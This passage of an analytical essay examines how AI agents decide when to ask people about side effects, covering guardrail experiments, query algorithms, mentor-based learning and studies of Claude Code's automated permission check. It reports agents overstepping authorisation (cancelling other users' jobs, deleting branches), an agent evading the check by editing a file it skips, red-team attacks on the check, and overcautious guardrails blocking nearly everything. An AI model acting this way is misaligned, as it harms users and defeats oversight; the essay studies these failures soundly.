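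With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. Loosening the limit on acceptable risk didn't change this, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the harm. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine exploded often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

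For comparison, the experiments also included a guardrail that used the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. With a strict enough limit on risk, this one had almost no explosions, and it generally allowed more reward than the averaging guardrail did. No setting of α could fully make up for not knowing how the game worked. Likewise, on the server, knowing which directories hold last copies would help more than any adjustment to how suspicious the agent is.

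The game is tiny, and the true theory is always one of the 1,024 combinations the agent considers. A real agent might not consider the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list "upper-bounding overcautiousness" as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. An administrator's records of past clean-ups could show the agent many deletions that nobody minded and weaken the theory that every cryptic directory is precious.

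### Getting more out of each check

Christiano's position doesn't require a separate question for every flag, because one answer can cover many similar effects. Suppose the agent sorts the 500 changes into 20 batches of 25, and the 5 objectionable ones fall into 5 different batches. It asks about each batch, gets 15 approvals, and then asks separately about each of the 125 changes in the other 5 batches. That takes 145 questions instead of 500, and the total loss, including 5 detours, falls from 525 minutes to 170.

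Batching works well if the items follow a rule that the reviewer understands, such as everything a particular program generated and can generate again, but badly if the agent grouped them because it couldn't tell them apart. The forgotten backup would then be in a batch of crash dumps, and a reviewer who approved deleting old dumps would also be approving the loss of the backup. Batching relies on the assumption that items that look alike to the agent matter equally to people, and the false alarms arose because that assumption is wrong.

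A second, closer check could also filter the flags. Of the 104 flags in the first example, 4.5 on average are correct and 99.5 are false alarms. If the second check also catches 90% of the objectionable effects and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, about 4 correct flags and 10 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 4% to 29%, and a third check of the same quality would raise it to 79%. Yudkowsky's team could use this approach. If 400 quick checks clear nine items in ten, 40 remain, which is the most the team can check in detail.

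Each check also misses some of the real problems. Two checks catch 81% of the objectionable effects and three catch 73%, so someone who mainly fears a missed catastrophe may not want the extra checks. The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If the second check uses the same file names and dates as the first, it will probably repeat the first one's false alarms and clear the same disguised backup. It needs new information, such as the contents of the file or a call to its owner. When problems are extremely rare, even good checks may not be enough. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one more check of this quality raises the precision from 0.2% to only about 2%.

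*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to them. Waiting should suit the server agent better than a security team, because a deletion does no damage until the agent carries it out, whereas an intruder may do more damage while the staff wait. Waiting does have a downside for the agent when the disk is about to fill up.

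A false alarm also matters less if the agent has another way to do the job. If it took a 5-minute detour around each of the 104 flagged effects, it would lose 520 minutes, nearly all of them needlessly. With half-minute detours it would lose 52 minutes, and it would matter little that 96% of the flags were wrong. On many computers, the agent can take such a short detour by moving doubtful files to a holding folder and deleting them a month later if nobody has complained.

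On a full disk, though, moving files to a holding folder frees no space. The agent could move them to another machine, but only until that one fills up too. If every way to free two terabytes involves a flagged effect, the agent has to ask, take the risk or give up. The game that Bengio and colleagues used ended if the guardrail rejected every action.

Yudkowsky had much bigger tasks in mind than clearing a disk. He wrote that he would be a lot less worried if a simple, trainable concept covered everything an AI shouldn't do and still allowed what he called pivotal acts. These are drastic interventions that he hoped a limited AI could carry out to improve humanity's chances of survival. An agent given such a task may be unable to avoid the flags by choosing a gentler plan, because any plan that works would change a great deal.

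## Can the agent ask few enough questions, and do people answer them well?

An agent doesn't have to ask about every effect it is unsure of. For example, if it can free enough disk space without deleting a folder that someone might want, it can leave that folder alone without asking. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses this idea in an algorithm for choosing which questions to ask.

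### Asking only what could change the plan

Their agent describes the world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a file exists. It knows that some features are free, meaning the user doesn't mind it changing them, and that others are locked, meaning it must never change them. The rest are unknown. The agent can ask the user about these, and it treats each one as locked until the user says it is free.

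To find out which questions could be useful, the algorithm first finds the best plan assuming the agent may change every unknown feature. It then rules out changing different combinations of the unknown features that plan affects, and finds the best plan for each combination. These plans may change other unknown features, so it repeats the process until no new ones appear. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and slower ones involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot may need to ask about the carpet, two boxes and one door, but it never needs to ask about a third box and another door, because no set of answers would give it a reason to touch them.

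Suppose the server agent needs 2,000 gigabytes and knows it may clear 800 gigabytes of caches. It doesn't know whether it may delete 700 gigabytes of old logs, delete 500 gigabytes of crash dumps, or move a 500-gigabyte backup to another machine. The disk also holds 300 small folders, totaling 100 gigabytes, that the agent knows nothing about. The caches, the logs and either the dumps or the backup would free exactly enough space. Without the logs, everything else comes to only 1,900 gigabytes. The small folders therefore can't affect the plan, and the agent has three things to ask about instead of 303.

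The 2018 algorithm is for an agent that already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, with a question about a limited number of features, to find a better plan. Suppose the server agent could reach its target in nine hours by compressing files it knows it may compress. Deleting the logs and dumps would take one hour, and deleting the logs and moving the backup would take three. The agent may ask about two of the three unknown features. For each possible question, it finds the case in which a different question would have saved the most additional time. The time lost in that case is the question's maximum regret, and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

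| Agent asks about | Worst case: user would allow only | Time taken | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and dumps | Logs and backup | 9 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Logs and backup | Logs and dumps | 9 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Dumps and backup | Logs and dumps | 9 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |

The agent asks about the logs and dumps. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes, which is useful if its objection predictor is poor. But it would ask the same question even if it had strong reasons to think the user would refuse to give up the dumps.

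If the administrator needs the space within six hours, the nine-hour plan is useless and the agent has no known safe plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. Its agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or can show that none exists, and it does use probabilities. One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the server case. Applied to the server, that example's numbers give a 50% chance that the user will let the agent delete the logs, a 60% chance for the dumps and a 60% chance for the backup.

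It may seem natural to start with whatever the user is most likely to allow. An agent that does this asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the logs is better, because both plans need them and a refusal settles the matter immediately. If the user agrees, the agent asks about the dumps, and it asks about the backup only if the user wants to keep the dumps. The expected number of questions is

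0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

The chance that the user will allow either plan is only 42%. Otherwise, the agent reports that it can't free enough space safely.

Finding the best order of questions becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose each question by how much it helps to establish whether a safe plan exists. In their tests, this method did nearly as well as the best order and took much less computation.

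How many questions this saves depends on the task. It works very well when a few large items determine the plan. But if the agent needs to delete any 200 of 400 equally large files, every file is relevant because any one could replace another. If people would object to losing 10 of the 400, the agent would have to ask about 205 files on average to get 200 approvals. Finding the relevant features would also be a problem, since in the worst case the work doubles with each one.

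Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its actions will do and that the user understands the features the agent asks about. Their 2018 paper mostly assumes that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. On a real server, someone who lets the agent delete one crash dump would probably let it delete the next one too, and the agent should be able to learn from that.

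### Learning from a mentor

An agent that works on the server for years should need to ask fewer questions as it gains experience. Several theorists have studied whether such an agent could eventually work with almost no help without causing a disaster first. In their models, the agent can ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do in the current situation.

The agent needs a mentor because some things are too dangerous to learn by trying. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low, and the agent can't tell which is which until it has chosen.

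*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies a pessimistic agent that can ask for help. The agent uses Bayesian inference, assigning probabilities to different theories of the world and updating them as it learns. Plaut and colleagues object that the agent has to start with a set of theories that includes the true one, or something close to it, and that the updating has to be feasible to compute. They also note that any reward guarantees in this line of work don't count earlier errors against the agent, because they cover only its performance in the situations it has actually reached. An agent that has already deleted the backup could therefore count as successful if it does as well as possible without it.

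*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor for help, without using Bayesian inference. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Each action has some probability of avoiding one, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. An agent that makes 1,000 deletions, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Ideally, both the regret and the share of decisions the agent asks about would approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

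They first proved that no agent can achieve this in general. If the share of decisions it asks about shrinks to zero, in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of file, and an answer about one kind reveals nothing about the others. If it asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds. If half its guesses were wrong, it would make about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake had only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one would be about 1 in 77,000.

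The agent can succeed under stronger assumptions. It has to know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set has to be simple enough to learn in a technical sense. For some sets, such as rules with a single cut-off ("delete crash dumps older than a certain age"), the proof also requires that no adversary picks the exact situations the agent will face. Finally, the mentor's advice about one situation has to remain nearly as good in similar ones. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, then

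change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

The algorithm learns from the mentor's answers and mostly follows what it has learned. Before it acts, it measures how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor, when asked, chose the same action. If the distance is too large, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random sometimes to keep improving. The learning makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

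In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also do their job well. They compared the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same place, so an agent that ruins its situation early falls further behind at every later step. They proved that the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero. As far as they know, this was the first such proof for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and endlessly varied situations without being reset.

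However, the rate of asking may approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent makes T decisions, the upper bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means, ignoring constants and other factors.

| Numbers describing each situation | Share of a million decisions it may ask about | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
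|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask far less often, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. Ten numbers is also not many for describing a file and everything that depends on it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest that existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

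The requirement to measure distance perfectly seems to be a more serious problem for the server. If the agent knows only each file's name, size, age and owner, it may measure the forgotten backup as close to a crash dump that the mentor was happy to delete, and so delete the backup without asking. Plaut and colleagues would call this a bad description of the files, because a good one would put the backup far from the dump. They point out that the agent only has to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is easier than constructing a good description. But to recognise that the backup is unfamiliar, the agent still has to know which differences between files matter.

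Recognising unfamiliar situations has proved difficult even in a video game. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. They then tested several rules for when the agent should hand over to a mentor. Two simple rules did best. One was to hand over when the agent gave even its most likely action a low probability. The other was to hand over at random moments, which mostly helps an agent that has been stuck for a while. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over on randomly chosen levels.

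There may also be too few mentors. Plaut accepts that asking can become unworkable if each supervisor has too many agents, but thinks people shouldn't use agents for high-stakes work that they can't at least partly supervise. Commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, so he also studies agents that have nobody to ask. In his 2026 work with Liaw, an agent can either act or take a safe option that earns nothing. It first acts in slightly unfamiliar situations, then in less familiar ones as it learns. They proved that its average regret approaches zero if situations arrive independently from the same distribution and the reward for acting never drops suddenly as situations become less familiar. The second condition fails if a file that looks like a crash dump is actually the last surviving backup.

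In the proofs that involve a mentor, the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers the thousandth question as carefully as the first, but people may become less careful as they answer more questions.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people notice a dangerous request from Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not what for. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests to run commands. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

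The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding a person after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%.

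Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default for many users. The testers had no stake in the files, whereas an administrator might be more careful with the company's server, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and people who got through 50 requests may have read least from the start. The published results don't show how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

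Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence about what caused the difference, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs.

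Even if reviewers on a real server did several times better than the testers, asking would be much less valuable than the earlier calculations assumed. Take the folder of processed results, with a 1% chance that people would object to losing it. Deleting it without asking had an expected loss of 10 minutes, and taking a detour lost 5. If the reviewer stops a share r of the deletions that people would object to, and never stops a harmless one, the expected loss from asking is

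1 + 0.01 × [5r + 1,000(1 − r)]

| Share of objectionable deletions the reviewer stops | Expected loss from asking, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 5.0 |
| 17% | 9.3 |
| 13.6% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 10.5 |

Asking is better than the detour only if the reviewer catches at least about 60% of the problems. If the reviewer catches only 5%, asking is worse than deleting the folder without asking, because the question takes a minute and almost never prevents a problem.

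Asking about all 500 changes made sense in the previous section, but it works badly with a reviewer like this. Suppose one person answers every question, catching 17% of the problems in the first 50 changes and 5% after that. The expected loss is then about 5,190 minutes, compared with 5,000 for making all the changes without asking and 2,500 for avoiding them all. An agent that doesn't know its reviewer has stopped reading will keep asking, even though that is the worst of the three options.

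### What approval rates can tell us

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. Some users may have stopped reading the requests before approving them, so the share that were false alarms could be lower than 97%.

Let b be the share of requests that are objectionable, r the share of those that users reject, and w the share of harmless requests that they reject for other reasons, such as having changed their minds. Then

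share rejected = br + (1 − b)w

If users reject every objectionable request and nothing else, a 3% rejection rate means that 3% of requests are objectionable. If they catch only 13.6% of the objectionable ones, as the testers did, and still reject nothing else, the figure is 22%. If they reject 3% of requests regardless of content, the rejection rate can't be used to estimate b. Although the approval rate can't establish it, the true share is probably well below 22%, since Anthropic itself thinks that most requests are for safe, routine commands.

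This is a problem for Christiano's proposal as well as for anyone counting false alarms. Suppose an agent learns to predict objections from users' approvals. If the users pay as little attention as the testers did, a perfectly calibrated predictor of their answers would predict only a 13.6% chance that they object to a clearly dangerous command. Christiano's suggestion of evaluating a small share of cases thoroughly would give the agent better answers to learn from.

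Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written their own rules allowing certain commands without a question, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. An agent that asks too often may therefore lead users to turn off the important questions along with the rest.

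### Plans, checkpoints and clearer questions

Users seem much more willing to reject plans than individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which seems plausible because a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the purpose the user chose it for.

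But one plan covers many actions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Suppose a plan covers 16 actions and a user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one. The user would then have a reason to reject 39% of such plans, even if they read them no more carefully than individual requests. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to side effects, such as wanting a different design. Testing whether people notice dangers in plans would require hiding dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic's vendor did with single commands.

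Even on this less favorable reading, reviewing plans has an advantage, because one question replaces 16. But plan review can miss errors in the commands that carry out the plan. In the accident that TechRadar reported, a reviewer could have carefully read the plan to clear out a test folder and still approved it, because the fault was in the command.

An agent can stop at intervals to have its work checked, which is a middle course between users approving only the initial plan and approving every action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when these checks should happen in *When Should Users Check?* They first watched eight people supervise AI agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, participants typically went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the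 error, corrected it, and had the agent redo what followed. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model for choosing the checkpoints that minimize expected total time. As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a job has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of error, and a check takes one minute and catches every error. If a check finds an error, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check.

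| Steps between checks | Expected total time in minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62 |
| 5 | 42 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 30 | 77 |

Checking after every step wastes time, but so does waiting until the end, because the agent then has to repeat more work. Checking every 5 steps or every 10 works almost equally well, so the agent doesn't need a very precise estimate of its error rate.

They then had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes, both with the model's intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced average completion time by 13.54%. People evidently don't mind being interrupted if it saves them work.

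The study measured time and preference but didn't test whether people would catch a harmful side effect. Its model also assumes that people can correct a mistake and have the agent try again. That assumption holds for a spreadsheet, but if the server agent deletes the last copy of the customer records at step 7, a check after step 10 comes too late. The agent has to stop for a check before any change that nobody can undo, even if that isn't the most efficient moment.

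Agents may also ask too little, because developers reward them for finishing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that common tests and product statistics favour agents that guess over agents that pause. It cites an observation that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. An agent trained on such scores would learn to avoid asking questions, including ones a reviewer would gladly have answered.

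Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want agents to say exactly what is missing. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, instead of saying that it needs more information. Similarly, a good question about the backup might say that the directory appears to hold customer records from before the migration, and that the agent has found no other copy. An administrator would be much more likely to stop and think about that than about a delete command with a cryptic directory name. But the agent can only write such a question if it has already worked out why somebody might object.

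## How well current AI systems predict what people would object to

Yudkowsky's worry about false alarms and Christiano's answer to it both concern an agent that predicts objections poorly. Companies now use objection predictors on real work, and researchers have tested several, so we can ask how poor their predictions are.

### A quick check and a slower one

The automated check in Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is close to an objection predictor because it has to decide whether the user would have approved what the agent is about to do. The check ignores actions that only read files, and it ignores edits inside the project folder because users can review those later in version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a first stage, where a language model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in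 doubt. If the model blocks an action, it gets the same material again in a second stage and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

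Like the follow-up checks discussed earlier, the second stage removes false alarms but adds misses. It removes about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions and lets through about 10 more of every 100 overstepping actions.

This trade is worthwhile only if the agent rarely oversteps. Suppose, as on the server, that a miss loses 1,000 minutes and a false alarm leads to a 5-minute detour. If 50 actions in 10,000 overstep, the second stage saves about 4,000 minutes of detours but loses about 5,200 through extra misses. If only 10 overstep, it still saves about 4,000 minutes but loses only about 1,000. The break-even rate is about 39 in 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't say what the real rate is.

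The second stage also reduces how often false alarms interrupt the user. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after 20 blocked actions in a session. False alarms alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions with only the first stage, and after about 5,000 with both. As in the earlier precision table, about half of all flags would be correct if 5 actions in 1,000 overstepped, which is not the flood that Yudkowsky expected.

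The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest cases. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so that stage's 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new ones.

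In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. On the server, such a check might identify deleting a database backup as dangerous and still take "get rid of the old stuff" as permission.

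Anthropic has since designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. The rule supplements a learned predictor with a forbidden list of the kind Weld and Etzioni proposed.

### The same check on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues reported much worse results for the same check in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope was not. A user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had nearly identical names. The other requests were to delete old code branches, delete stored files or restart services. For each request, a fixed rule based on details such as the ticket number and the owner determined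 what the agent was allowed to touch.

The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The check missed 115 of those 142, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, or 19.8%.

Anthropic's own examples of what the check should block include mistakes on ordinary requests, such as an agent that is told to "cancel my job" and picks the closest name, or one that deletes a batch of branches after a vague request to clean up. In the stress test, the check missed 17 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations and 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions.

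Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because the check often didn't run. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the file that listed the jobs. By design, the check skips such edits inside the project folder, so it missed all 51 unauthorised edits out of 93. This would matter less in an ordinary programming project, where editing a file doesn't cancel anybody's job.

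Among the 160 changes that did reach the check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the remaining difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of work tested. Anthropic used ordinary actions and accidental overreach, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The two false-alarm rates are compatible. If 1% of ordinary actions were as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' test and the other 99% never caused a false alarm, the overall rate would be about 0.3%.

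The check also barely distinguished unauthorised changes from authorised ones. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised changes it evaluated and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a flag would not have helped an administrator tell which kind a change was. The pooled figures are skewed slightly by repeated attempts to restart services that the check kept blocking. It did somewhat better on job cancellations, blocking 15 of the 30 unauthorised ones it evaluated and 6 of the 17 authorised ones.

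When the request concerned production systems instead of development ones, the check blocked more of everything but was not much better at separating the changes it should block from the rest. Over all changes, false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

The check also seemed to respond to the size of an action. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request named a single target, but 77.6% when the request covered a broad group. Ji and colleagues suspect that the check treats batch operations as risky instead of working out whether the request covers each target. If so, it is substituting "big" for "important", which Christiano hoped a learner would outgrow. But the evidence is weak, because the mix of tasks differed between the two kinds of request and the pattern mostly disappeared within individual tasks.

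### Why the check knows so little

The check has to determine whether a job belongs to the user, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the output of earlier commands, because an attacker could hide instructions there. If the agent looked up a job's owner before cancelling it, the check doesn't receive what it found. Yudkowsky gives two explanations for false alarms, missing information and missing cognitive capacity. Missing information seems to account for more of this result.

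More information can help if designers choose it carefully. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check by inserting dangerous actions into records of real programming work. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger check caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. But the check did worse on the overstepping cases when Anthropic gave it all of the agent's explanations and command output. Anthropic thinks that a longer record is harder to read and lets the agent's view influence the decision more.

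The stress test also has limits. Ji and colleagues used one model and ran each request once. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who reviewed 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The researchers used a rule to decide what was authorised rather than asking the people affected, although few people would be happy if somebody else's agent cancelled their job. The check may also have improved since April. It did far better in Anthropic's later study with paid testers, but the planted commands there were clearly dangerous, whereas those in the stress test often looked routine and were wrong only because of whose job or branch they affected.

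Even with all these errors, the check helped a little. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without it.

### Predicting one person's answer

A check that uses information about the user as well as the command might do better. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how predictable people's choices are. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. Participants could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

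The predictor combined a language model, which read a person's earlier answers, with a method for finding people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of permanent decisions correctly. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed 5,244 of 7,563 requests. The predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of cases where people wanted it withheld, and withheld it in 14.8% of cases where they were happy to share.

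Predictions were much more accurate when the system had some of the person's earlier answers. Without any, accuracy was 66.9%, which is lower than always guessing "yes" would score. With answers to between one and four earlier requests, it rose to 77.7%. An agent new to a company would have no earlier answers, only general facts about its users.

The model was 94.4% accurate on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. If a confident prediction that somebody won't mind is wrong 5.6% of the time, and asking takes one minute and a detour takes five, the earlier expected-loss rule allows the agent to proceed without asking only when a mistake would lose less than about 23 minutes. That accuracy is high enough for a cache but far too low for the folder of processed results.

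These figures also leave out the decisions that people found hard to settle. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on permanent answers, which participants gave to about 45% of requests on average. For the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again.

People disagreed most about some of the most sensitive data. Nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, but opinion on account credentials was split almost evenly. An agent that knows only what people in general think would be right about credentials only about half the time, and a mistake there could do a lot of harm. Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, averaging 69.7% for the fifth of participants whom the model predicted worst and 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best. One person freely shared travel and health data but tended to refuse to share shopping and finance data,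 and the model was right about that person only 49% of the time.

Some of the answers were also uninformed. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and an agent that learned from their answers would tend to share it too.

### Preferences people have not formed yet

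An agent can't predict an answer from a person's past choices if the person has never considered the question. *ACCORD* (2026) tested how agents cope with this when shopping and booking travel for simulated users. Some users had a requirement they hadn't mentioned, such as a shoe size, or a preference they would give up if necessary. Others wanted something unavailable and had to settle for less. Some preferences formed only when the agent mentioned an option. For instance, a user who had never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes might want them on learning that they exist.

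The forgotten backup is much like the carbon-fibre plates, because the administrator won't have an opinion about it until the agent mentions the old customer records.

The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. This is a strict measure. The shopping tasks had about five preferences each, so an agent that independently met each one 76% of the time would meet all five only about a quarter of the time. In those tasks, models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on requirements that users had simply not mentioned, but only between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that the agent had to trigger.

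*ACCORD* also tested an instruction that made the agent state, before each step, whether it was unsure about a preference that mattered to the decision. The instruction didn't reliably help. The weaker models asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns. Llama 3.1 finished 95.7% of the travel tasks without the instruction and 22.5% with it. In the same tasks, the instruction led Claude to send its user about 7.5 messages instead of 4.5, but it did no better overall. These results suggest that an agent that predicts preferences poorly can't be relied on to recognise when its predictions are likely to be wrong, even when told to check.

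This evidence has limits. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated users had instructions to reveal a triggered preference only if the agent mentioned the exact feature, and to deflect general questions, whereas a real shopper might volunteer more. Their preferences were also about the task itself, and failing to mention carbon-fibre plates isn't a harmful side effect. Still, an agent that fails to mention a relevant feature of a shoe seems quite likely to overlook a relevant fact about a directory.

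### Objecting to not being asked

People may also object to an action even when they like its result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. One task was to find a payment deadline in a folder of documents. In another, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor.

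The email worried students most. They rated their trust in the agent for this task at 3.10 out of 5, the lowest of the five tasks, and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. They were less worried when it checked whether the right version of an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake there could have affected a grade. They were surprised that the agent sent messages and wrote files without warning. Some regretted handing over a task even when they rated the result a success, because they hadn't seen beforehand what the agent was going to do.

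Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, more than when the stakes are high. A single email task can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of visibility. The comparison with the assignment is also not quite fair, because there the agent only checked the files and the student submitted them. The study used 20 students from one department, a test email account and invented documents, so it is better evidence that this kind of regret exists than of how common it is.

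Objections are harder to predict if people often mind not being consulted, even when they have no complaint about the result. An agent could correctly predict that a student would be happy with every word of an email and still miss that the student would mind it being sent unseen, even though the task description told the agent to send it. This resembles the consent errors in Anthropic's check, where a request covered the general aim but the user would have wanted a say in a particular step. Similarly, the research team might agree that an old directory on the server was worthless and still be annoyed that nobody asked them.

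### Knowing what is bad and knowing what will happen

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that language models can already identify which outcomes people think are bad. If so, any capable model can now do one thing that Yudkowsky expected to be hard to teach. For example, a capable model will answer yes when asked whether a company would mind losing the only copy of its customer records.

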